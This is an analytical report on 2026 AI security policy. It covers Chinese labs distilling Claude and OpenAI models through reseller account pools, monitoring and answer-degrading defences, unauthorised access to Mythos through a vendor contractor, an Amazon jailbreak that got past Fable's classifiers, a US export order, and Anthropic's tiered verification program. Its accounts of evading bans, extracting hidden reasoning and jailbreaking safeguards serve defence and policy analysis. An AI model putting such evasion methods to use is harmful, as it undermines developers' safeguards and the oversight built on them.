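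Anthropic said it had traced each campaign with high confidence. Its evidence included network addresses, details in the requests that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. It did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders cannot verify much of this. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared.

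### Larger campaigns followed

Distillation continued after the bans and the publicity. Anthropic's September report described campaigns by seven Chinese companies since February. The totals it gave for five of them add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly 12 times the February figure. Alibaba accounted for 151 million of these between May and July. Anthropic may have become better at finding campaigns, so the real growth could be smaller.

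Closing accounts had little lasting effect on Alibaba, which had two main pools of them. When Anthropic banned the first pool, of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. Some of these accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and another Chinese company, Xiaomi, which suggests that all three were buying from the same resellers.

According to Anthropic, the Chinese company Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and returned Claude's answers as if its own Kimi model had written them. It also kept some of the exchanges as training data. One customer, which Anthropic thinks was probably linked to China's army, asked Kimi to analyse surveillance camera data about one person, and the request went to Claude. Anthropic bars such customers, but this one used Claude without knowing it.

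In *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, OpenAI reported a similar effort to extract its models' hidden reasoning. On 24 and 25 July 2026, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests that followed the same pattern, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. OpenAI then found related activity among more than 15,000 users and had shut it down by 28 July (The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*). It attributed the core of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but wasn't sure that one group was behind all of it. Johnson notes that the company offered no hard evidence for naming Moonshot (*OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, 2026).

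### Finding the group behind the accounts

Readers can use the reported numbers, which are all approximate, to work out how heavily each account was used. Uren reports that the Alibaba figures for 22 April to 5 June come from a letter Anthropic sent to Congress in June.

| Campaign | Requests | Accounts | Days | Requests per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July peak | 16,000 | 4,000 | 2 | 2 |
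| Moonshot's forwarded requests | 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | 6 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 1,500 | 20 | 13 |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 45 | 26 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | 3 million | 3,500 | 1 | about 860 |

A limit on each account's requests would have caught only the last of these campaigns, and perhaps not even that one, because an honest customer's coding agent can send hundreds of requests in a day.

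Usage monitoring therefore has to look for connections between accounts. Anthropic found that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests with coordinated timing. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) recommends further signals, such as new accounts that reach their maximum usage immediately. Once investigators have tied a cluster of accounts to an organisation, the developer can ban them all at once.

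Even a good detector will flag many innocent customers, because distillers are rare. A service might have 10 million accounts, 24,000 of which belong to distillers. A detector that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 22,800 distiller accounts and about 99,800 innocent ones, so more than four in five flagged accounts would be innocent.

Requiring a connection between accounts removes many of these false alarms, but honest users' accounts can be connected too. A university class may send nearly identical requests from one network the evening before a deadline, and a start-up may pay for 30 accounts with one card. Toner warned the Senate that many measures against distillation would probably flag legitimate activity and interfere with ordinary business. Anthropic sometimes asks suspicious users to verify their identity and bans only those who fail. This approach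 is less likely to ban honest users, but a reseller can also pass the check by recruiting someone with a passport.

Monitoring reduces users' privacy, because the developer has to keep requests and examine some of them. Anthropic could describe the surveillance data in its report only because it had seen what the user sent. The same records contained passwords and internal code from an engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company who thought he or she was using Kimi. A law firm or hospital might reasonably object to a supplier seeing that much, though Anthropic argues that it can't safely offer its most advanced biological abilities without keeping some data.

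A distiller can spread its accounts over several developers, so that each sees only a small part of the campaign. Developers can combine what they see by sharing network addresses and other signs of a campaign. Anthropic shares these with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities, and OpenAI sent its July findings to the government and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

Sharing also matters because distillers go where the defences are weakest. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to distil the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Fable model and gave up when the safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu's staff then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

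### Making the answers less useful

A developer can also reduce what a distiller learns from each answer. Claude, for example, now shows a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text. This helps, but *The Distillation Game* found that student models still learned something from summaries.

*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) tested a more active defence. The teacher model first wrote good reasoning, and a second step rewrote it to make it worse as training material. Two student models trained on the rewritten version did worse. Telling the teacher to write unhelpful reasoning from the start had little effect, and the students' accuracy stayed within 3% of normal.

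The American agencies recommend "subtly" altering the answers sent to suspected distillers. This is risky if most suspects are innocent, because a customer may build the slightly worse answers into a product without knowing it, whereas a customer who loses an account can complain. The method seems better suited to hidden or summarised reasoning, which few honest customers need word for word, than to answers.

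### How much ability does it transfer?

The three agencies call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy. Toner had told the Senate in April that distillation clearly helps those companies but is unlikely to be the main reason they keep up. She pointed out that Chinese researchers are innovative and that people and ideas also leave American companies in other ways.

Lambert estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens in the February campaigns, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. Olmo 3, an open model he had worked on, used about 20 billion tokens at the comparable stage of training. So the two companies' data was enough to make a real difference, while DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to matter much. He added that training on a particular teacher model's answers sometimes makes a student model worse, and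 that it takes research to make the answers useful.

By August, Lambert thought the benefit was shrinking (*How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*). Saved answers are most useful for getting a student started in a new field, but developers now get a growing share of the final performance from the practice stage, where the student learns from its own attempts. The strongest model also often isn't the best teacher. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) also argues that the big gains come from practice. Beren works at Zyphra, an AI company that distils other models, and so has practical experience but also a stake in the argument.

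But Lambert also says that a typical set of training examples contains around a million prompts, which makes the developers' task look harder. If Anthropic had blocked 90% of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, Alibaba would still have had about 15 million. A developer that wants to prevent distillation, and not just make it expensive, has to block nearly all of the exchanges.

The agencies' advisory is weaker evidence than its confident tone suggests. It says that DeepSeek distilled models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. However, OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but they don't say so. They also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, whereas Lambert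 thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have had much effect on K3. The agencies may have secret evidence, but it is hard to accept from what they have published that distillation is the core of these companies' work.

The best evidence that distillation matters is that Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5 after American companies made distillation harder. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that a person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation. This is one anonymous source, and new limits on rented chips arrived at about the same time. Zhipu also released a smaller update, GLM-5.4, that month.

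Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the safeguards to slow such intermediate releases in the near term, and the chip limits to do more damage to the next big models (VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026)). Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback that would hurt independent companies more than large ones with plenty of their own data. If they are right, a developer gains some months by blocking distillation, roughly as much as it gains by protecting its weights.

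### Replies and motives

In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable on a large scale. Moonshot has since denied that Kimi K3's improvements came from distillation and credited them to changes in the model's design. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson responded to the accusation by saying that China's progress came from "self-reliance" (Gokce (2026), in *China says AI progress driven by ‘self-reliance’*). China's commerce ministry later called the American allegations groundless, described distillation as normal practice, and said that American companies distil Chinese models too (Xinhua (2026), in *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*).

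Chen and Zhang (2026) asked Alibaba about the June letter for *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, but received no comment. They quote Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at SenseTime, calling Anthropic's accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic later accused SenseTime as well.

American developers have a commercial interest in making these accusations, because cheap Chinese models take customers from them. Anthropic also favours strict export controls on chips, and argued in its February report that distillation strengthened the case for them. Critics add that American companies have themselves been accused of training on other people's data without permission, as Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* points out. The charge of hypocrisy is fair, but it doesn't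 show that the developers' accusations are false.

Some evidence comes from Chinese documents rather than American companies' claims. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, and found that Chinese companies and universities widely use American models' answers to train their own (The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*). The documents are strong evidence of distillation in general, but they don't prove that a particular company bought thousands of fake accounts.

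In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert objects to the term "distillation attack". He accepts that some Chinese companies break into protected reasoning and that American companies should stop them, but he fears the phrase will discredit a technique that academics and small companies need. The White House has made a similar distinction. The Institute for Law & AI quotes Kratsios calling legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating open models.

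### What governments have done

Distillation isn't illegal in itself. A company that distils Claude to build a competitor breaks Anthropic's terms of service, but a contract is hard to enforce against someone in another country who signed up under a false name.

In April 2026 the US government promised to share information, help develop good practices and explore ways to hold foreign companies accountable. Alibaba's campaign began within weeks. In June the Commerce Department was preparing to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on the Entity List, but the administration held back to avoid a quarrel with Beijing, according to Uren. American officials raised the subject with Chinese regulators in July. The Chinese side said it was open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitment. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then warned publicly that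 sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table".

In September, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies over distillation. By mid-October, the US had put no company on the Entity List for distillation (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). The November rule on rented chips was a more serious obstacle to these companies, because a company that distills another model still needs computing power to train its own.

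An Entity List designation would punish a company that buys Claude accounts through resellers, but it would not directly stop the purchases, since resellers already ignore Anthropic's terms. Some companies have more to fear from this punishment than others. Anthropic told Congress that Alibaba has shares listed in New York and does business in the United States. Most people who run the resale market have no such shares or business, and they can keep collecting answers to sell.

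## Claude Mythos in 2026: selected organisations and a US government order

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it gave access only to organisations it had chosen, because the model was unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. By contrast, almost anyone with a payment card can open an ordinary Claude account, which is how resellers get thousands of them.

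Anthropic called the programme Project Glasswing and wanted it to give defenders a head start. According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, the model had already identified thousands of zero-day flaws in critical infrastructure. One flaw it found had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years, and Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*.

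A criminal could use the same ability to break in. Opinions differed on how much of the danger was real. The software developer Simon Willison thought the restriction sounded necessary (Willison 2026, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*). Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing".

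### Who got the Preview

Anthropic's 11 launch partners included Amazon's cloud division, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. MDSec screens customers for its hacking tool partly by charging a high price, but Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in free usage, so price was a barrier for few of its partners.

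On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and estimates that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people for most partners.

This criterion selects organisations by their need for the model, not by how far they can be trusted with it. A phone company that serves a whole country has a strong claim to help, but having thousands of employees and many contractors can make it harder to trust. Anthropic addressed trust separately by requiring each new organisation to meet security requirements before it got access. It declined to name the additional partners, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Withholding the names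 may have protected the partners from attackers seeking access to the model, but it also kept outsiders from warning Anthropic about a bad choice.

Having four times as many partners made a leak more likely, though Anthropic could at least close a leaking account once it noticed.

### The uninvited users

Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of members of a private online forum had been using Mythos without an invitation since the day of the announcement. The report relied on an anonymous source and on documents Bloomberg's reporters had seen.

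One of them worked as a contractor for Anthropic. The group reportedly combined that person's access with information about Anthropic's practices that hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, a start-up that helps train AI models, and guessed where to find Mythos. According to The Decoder's summary, the members used Mythos for harmless tasks such as building simple websites, not for cyberattacks. Bloomberg's source said the group could also use several other unreleased Anthropic models.

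Anthropic confirmed only part of this. It told CBS News that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through the environment of an outside vendor, one of a few that help it develop models. It said it had found no breach beyond that environment and no damage to its own systems (CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*). The company has apparently not published the results of its investigation, so the claim that the group did no hacking still rests on Bloomberg's source and documents.

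The contractor worked on Anthropic's side and the useful information came from another company, so the leak didn't come through a partner, and even perfect vetting of Apple and JPMorganChase would not have kept the group out. Anthropic presumably checked its vendor too, but it had hired the vendor to help develop models, not to defend critical software. David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, was right about the general risk when he told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access.

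Peter Williams likewise stole exploits from inside the company that made them, but he took files that he could sell. In the Mythos case, nobody stole the model's weights, as members of Congress noted in a letter published by Rep. Latta's office. The forum's members could keep the model's answers, but they had no copy of Mythos to post as a torrent.

Hosting the model should also have let Anthropic catch the group quickly, but they reportedly still had access two weeks later, when Bloomberg's report appeared. Anthropic said it was investigating "a report", which suggests that it may have learned of the problem from journalists. Monitoring for dangerous requests would probably have missed people building simple websites. Anthropic would have had a better chance of finding them by asking why anyone in that vendor's environment was using Mythos at all.

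Lindner went further and told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random online forum had got in, China already had too. The incident shows that a capable intelligence agency might have got in, but it isn't evidence that one did.

### A Korean phone company

The June expansion led to a different dispute, over a partner that Anthropic had approved. Kyunghyang Shinmun (2026), a Korean daily, summarised the Washington Post's account, which came from White House officials. Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 organisations that would get early access to a new version of Mythos, and the government approved the list. Officials then discovered that Anthropic had given access to about 50 more organisations, whose names it did not disclose for several days. When officials reviewed the names, they found a South Korean telecoms company suspected of ties to China.

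WIRED identified the company as SK Telecom, the country's largest mobile carrier, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*. The White House told Anthropic to end SK Telecom's access, and Anthropic did so right away (The Decoder's *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials*).

There is little public evidence against SK Telecom. Tom's Hardware found in the company's annual report that it earned about $1.9 million in China in 2024 and employed seven people there. Officials were apparently worried about its parent, SK Group, whose companies have large interests in Chinese semiconductors and energy. But the memory chip maker SK hynix belongs to the same group and got access to Mythos in the same expansion. SK Telecom denies having any ties to China. Anthropic doesn't seem to have shared the suspicion, since it named the company among its local partners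 when it opened an office in Seoul on 17 June.

Anthropic's ban on companies that are more than 50% Chinese-owned would not have excluded SK Telecom, because its parent is Korean. The White House seems to have asked more broadly whether the customer's owners had business that Beijing could threaten. Many large Asian and European companies would fail that test. Anthropic had said it planned the expansion after several weeks of close collaboration with the US government, but the two sides evidently hadn't agreed on what disqualifies a partner.

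When the White House objected, however, the supplier could end the recipient's access immediately, whereas American officials who lost confidence in what would happen to weapons in Syria had no way to get them back.

### The order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners and offered Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, to the public.

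At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreign national, anywhere in the world, use either model. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company failed to comply, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order covered immigrants and Anthropic's own foreign staff.

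The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Checking their location instead would have misclassified foreign nationals in the US and Americans abroad. Anthropic announced the same day that it was switching off both models for everyone (Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026)).

| Date in 2026 | Who could use Mythos 5 | Who could use Fable 5 |
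|---|---|---|
| 9 June | A small number of Glasswing partners | The public |
| 12 June | Nobody outside Anthropic | Nobody outside Anthropic |
| 26 June | More than 100 approved US organisations, once Anthropic restored their access | Nobody outside Anthropic |
| 1 July | Approved US organisations, with talks about adding others | The public |

Anthropic had offered Fable to hundreds of millions of people and began withdrawing it within hours of receiving the letter. By comparison, the CIA spent years trying to buy back Stinger missiles and recovered a few hundred at most. Anthropic had no list of its users' nationalities, however, so it could comply quickly only by cutting off Americans as well.

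### Why the government acted

Officials had at least two worries and did not fully explain either in public. The better documented one was a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found a method that made Fable identify flaws in software. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon is Anthropic's largest investor and a Glasswing partner, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the findings to the administration.

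What happened next is disputed. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called the jailbreak a minor risk and refused to fix it. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei also resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Anthropic said on 12 June that the government had given it only verbal evidence of the problem.

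The other worry was Chinese access to Mythos. A source told Albergotti that the White House suspected a China-linked group had used the model, but it was unclear which group or how it got in. An Anthropic spokesperson said officials had not raised Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak and the controls. Later in the month, Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) linked the concern to the South Korean phone company. The "China-linked group" may therefore have been a partner Anthropic had invited, rather than hackers.

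In the letter, Lutnick relied partly on a rule about goods that might reach foreign military intelligence services, including those of China and Russia. It is reasonable to fear that a model that can find unknown flaws in other countries' software might be passed on to them. That concern applies more to Mythos 5 than to Fable 5, which Anthropic had designed to refuse to look for such flaws.

### How serious was the jailbreak?

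Fable's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that examine each conversation and stop the model from answering if the conversation looks dangerous. Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin. Someone who gets past a classifier may therefore get only help that falls within this margin, such as ordinary debugging. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous ability, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) places Amazon's method in the safety margin.

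Anthropic's main evidence was a comparison with weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, could all identify the flaws described in Amazon's report. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration of an exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. If this is right, then at least as far as Amazon's method was concerned, the order withheld nothing that Chinese intelligence couldn't get from a Chinese company.

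Anthropic had a lot of money at stake in this comparison, but it reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government, and outsiders can repeat such a test. The company also made a good argument that no leading developer could release a new model if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall. Testers had found no universal jailbreak of Fable in thousands of hours of work before the launch, but Anthropic doubted that any developer could currently prevent all jailbreaks.

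The government's caution is still understandable. Anthropic had predicted that somebody would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually, and Amazon found a narrow one within a few days of the launch. Anthropic had also written on 2 June that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards good enough for releasing Mythos-level abilities to everyone. A week later it released Fable. This was consistent with the statement, because Fable was supposed to block those abilities, along with a lot of legitimate security work. But an official who remembered the statement might reasonably have wanted more time to check that Fable did block them.

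About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. The signatories included Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, and Katie Moussouris of Luta Security. They argued that models like Mythos were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Their argument supports Anthropic's case against the order but contradicts its claim that Mythos 5 was better at this than any other model. If the signatories are right, neither the order nor the restriction of Mythos to Glasswing partners kept much from America's enemies.

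Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four points: how far they take a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone can turn them into an attack, and how easily others can find them. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's method would score low on the first point. The scale could help officials decide when to act, although governments may not want developers to score jailbreaks of their own models.

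### Defenders lose access too

Some early testers, including the network equipment company Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos, still had Mythos Preview after 12 June because the order named only the two newer models. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost access (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*). The order therefore let two American companies keep using an older model with few safeguards while the public lost access to a newer one with strong safeguards.

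Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the eight weeks between 7 April and 2 June, or about 1,250 a week. At that rate, if every partner had stopped work for the two weeks until 26 June, this would have delayed the discovery of roughly 2,500 flaws. The real number is probably smaller, because some partners kept the Preview and others could use weaker models. Anthropic says partners find flaws faster than software makers can fix them, so many of those 2,500 would have been waiting for a repair anyway.

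Attackers lost Fable too, but those already using a different model or a stolen exploit were unaffected. Defenders who had built their daily routines around Mythos or Fable had to change them over a weekend. American allies worried about their dependence on decisions in Washington as well as the lost fortnight, and European officials told Semafor that this dependence frustrated them. In October, Ukrainian drone operators discovered that they depended on decisions about Starlink in a similar way.

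### How the controls came off

On 26 June, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again. After considering the "diversion risks", he decided that organisations on an approved list could have Mythos 5 without a licence, as could their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. The list covered more than 100 American companies and government agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

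The letter left the restrictions on Fable in place, even though Fable had stronger safeguards. This makes some sense as vetting, because the government knew who was on the list and knew nothing about Fable's millions of users. The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a few partners whose names it had shared with the government. Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June that created a voluntary review process. Developers can offer the government their strongest models for up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners.

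Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. According to a Reuters report cited by DW, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick said he could restore the restrictions if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's method more than 99% of the time. When a request is blocked, Fable passes it to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, and notifies the user. However, the new classifier stops harmless programming work more often. Government testers examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong.

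Fable returned to users worldwide on 1 July, but foreign Glasswing partners had to wait longer for Mythos 5. Although the licence requirement no longer applied, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on which partners could have the model. Anthropic also planned to give many more organisations access to Mythos-level capabilities through a verification programme for security work.

The government settled for better safeguards, monitoring, reports of misuse and a list of approved organisations. None of the published terms required Anthropic to check passports. Anthropic already had a version of most of these measures, so the main change may be that the government now has a say in how they work. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticised the government's repeated changes of course, which left users unsure what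 the rules would be next.

### Does nationality say who is dangerous?

A person's nationality provides some information about risk, because a government can put pressure on its own citizens. Anthropic relies on similar reasoning when it refuses to serve companies with Chinese owners. The best argument for an order that covered every country is probably that a ban on Chinese and Russian users alone would have been easy to evade. Smugglers bought restricted chips through Malaysia and Singapore, and someone could just as easily open a Claude account there.

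But the order excluded a great many people to reach a few. Suppose Fable had 150 million foreign users, 15,000 of them spies or criminals. A perfectly enforced ban would cut off about 10,000 innocent people for each dangerous one. The dangerous users would also have the strongest reason to get around it. Resellers already recruit people with genuine passports to pass identity checks, and they could presumably recruit Americans.

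The ban would not have applied to an American who wanted to misuse the model, and a jailbreak works equally well for users of any nationality. It would have excluded Peter Williams, the Australian who sold exploits to a Russian broker, but only by excluding every other Australian. In the April incident, the problem was that one member of the group had a contractor's access. That person's nationality isn't public, and checking it would not have fixed the vendor's environment.

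In his second letter, Lutnick conceded some of this. A Korean engineer at an approved American bank could now use Mythos 5, because the government had decided to trust the employer. It is better to vet employers, since they can investigate their staff and lose access if their staff misbehave. But the government still applied a nationality test, now to organisations instead of individuals. The approved list contained only US organisations, so a French security specialist at ENISA still couldn't use the model.

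In June, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed to check users' nationality themselves. A company that checked would be better prepared for another order and could keep serving Americans while it applied for licences. It would also have to collect identity documents from every user and protect them, even though nationality is a poor predictor of what a user will do.

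### Is using a model an export?

Lawyers doubted the Commerce Department had the power to issue the order. Many cloud companies were relying on BIS's old advice that remote use is not an export, and the government's earlier rule on AI models covered only their weights. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the June order treated API access as an export even though Congress had not passed the bill on remote access.

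The department often tells a company by private letter that it needs a licence, usually for sales of chip technology to particular customers in China. The order was one of these letters, but it applied to every foreigner in the world, which Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls unprecedented. Because the government didn't publish the letter, other developers couldn't tell what Anthropic had done wrong or whether their own models had the same problem.

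Legion LegalTech, a customer that used Fable and has employees in Canada, asked a court to strike down the order. The controls were gone within three weeks, so the court may never decide whether they were lawful.

Anthropic agreed in its June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set by law, with clear rules and technical evidence. Without such a process, Anthropic has to warn investors, as it did in its stock market prospectus, that the government could issue a similar order again (Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026)). A foreign hospital choosing a model to check its software also has to consider this risk. It could instead download a Chinese model, which may be weaker at the job but will remain available if US policy changes.

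## Access tiers for verified security and life-science users

Anthropic chose Project Glasswing's partners itself. That works for well-known companies such as Apple, but a hospital's three-person security team may need the same help, and Anthropic is unlikely to have heard of the team. During 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI therefore built programmes that people can apply to join. Everyone gets a model with strong safeguards, and verified users get the same model, or a related one, with fewer safeguards.

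According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in software, but if a user asks for an exploit or a penetration test (an authorised attempt to break into a system), the safeguards pass the request to a weaker model. Users Anthropic has vetted can use Mythos 5.1, which does more of this work. In May 2025, Anthropic was already vetting some users by hand and exempting them from its biology classifiers.

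The chance of a leak rises with the number of users, as it did for the 200 hypothetical recipients. If each user had a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of misusing the model or letting someone else use it, the chance of at least one incident in a year would be about 2.5% among 25 users, 7% among 75 and 95% among 3,000. A developer should therefore give thousands of verified users only the capabilities it can tolerate leaking, and keep the most dangerous ones for a much smaller group.

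### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the rules as of early December. The programme had one level of access until October, when Anthropic divided it into three.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming that flaws are real | Authorised break-ins, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
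| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

All three tiers include Mythos models, and the tier determines which requests the safeguards allow. By December, even a freelance researcher with a passport and a paid plan could apply for a Mythos model and expect an answer in two days, but could not expect permission to write attack tools with it.

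An individual who applies for Defense Access must show government photo identification and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must give its legal name, address and registration number. It must also attest that its staff need more than a password to log in, and that it replaces its API keys at least every seven days.

Anthropic asks applicants for Red Team Access to show evidence of professional standing. An established testing firm needs one piece of evidence in its own name, such as an accreditation from the industry body CREST or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. A smaller firm without any of these must have been registered for at least a year. It also needs public information about its services, two testers with certificates in offensive security, and a contract, report or client reference from the past 12 months.

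A company can also apply on behalf of its red team, the employees who attack its systems to test them. It has to name the team and its leader, show that it runs a serious security programme, and confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance. It must also provide certificates, published work or a past test report. Anthropic asks for evidence it can check independently, so a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

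All Red Team applicants must attest to stricter security measures, including background checks, company-controlled devices and logins that resist phishing (the use of fake websites to trick people into giving away their passwords).

Anthropic works with the US government to review every application for Specialized Access. Applicants must show that they have authority to test critical systems and list what they can't do with Red Team Access. Running a power grid alone doesn't qualify a company, because most operators need help with defence. However, according to the October version of Anthropic's page, Glasswing partners move into this tier without a new approval for current models, so some of the users with the most access passed an earlier check instead of this one.

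In every tier, Anthropic forbids mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overwhelm a service so that nobody can use it), physical damage, extortion and election interference. It also forbids any request with "stated malicious intent", but careful criminals can avoid this rule by hiding their intent.

### Which routes the rules close

Anthropic considers the risk of diversion before it approves anyone. The October page's reasons for refusal include "the risk that advanced capabilities could be diverted" and the risk that someone could compel an organisation to give access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, who might pass the capabilities on or use them for something else.

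Approval under Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program covers only one account, which Anthropic calls an organisation. *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email from Anthropic to a customer, gives the account's number and says that a team using several accounts must apply for each. A parent company therefore can't extend one subsidiary's approval to the whole group. But the approval is tied to the account rather than its owner, and the account number doesn't change when someone buys the company.

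The rules on API keys deal with theft and careless sharing. A key is a long password that a program sends with each request, and anyone who copies it can use the account. Keys for Defense Access expire within seven days. A seven-day key stolen at a random moment works for another three and a half days on average, so a reseller would have to keep stealing new ones. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will ban these keys in favour of temporary credentials that it issues only to a customer's verified systems. In Anthropic's own console, customers in the two higher tiers already have to turn keys off. These rules don't stop an authorised employee from logging in and entering a friend's questions.

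In the two higher tiers, administrators can add only people from the team named in the application. A company that relies on outside testers can't lend them its seats, because the testers' own firm is supposed to apply. In April, a contractor's access reportedly helped strangers reach Mythos Preview. This rule closes a similar route through customers, but not through Anthropic's own vendors. If a company exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces lose the special access until it removes someone.

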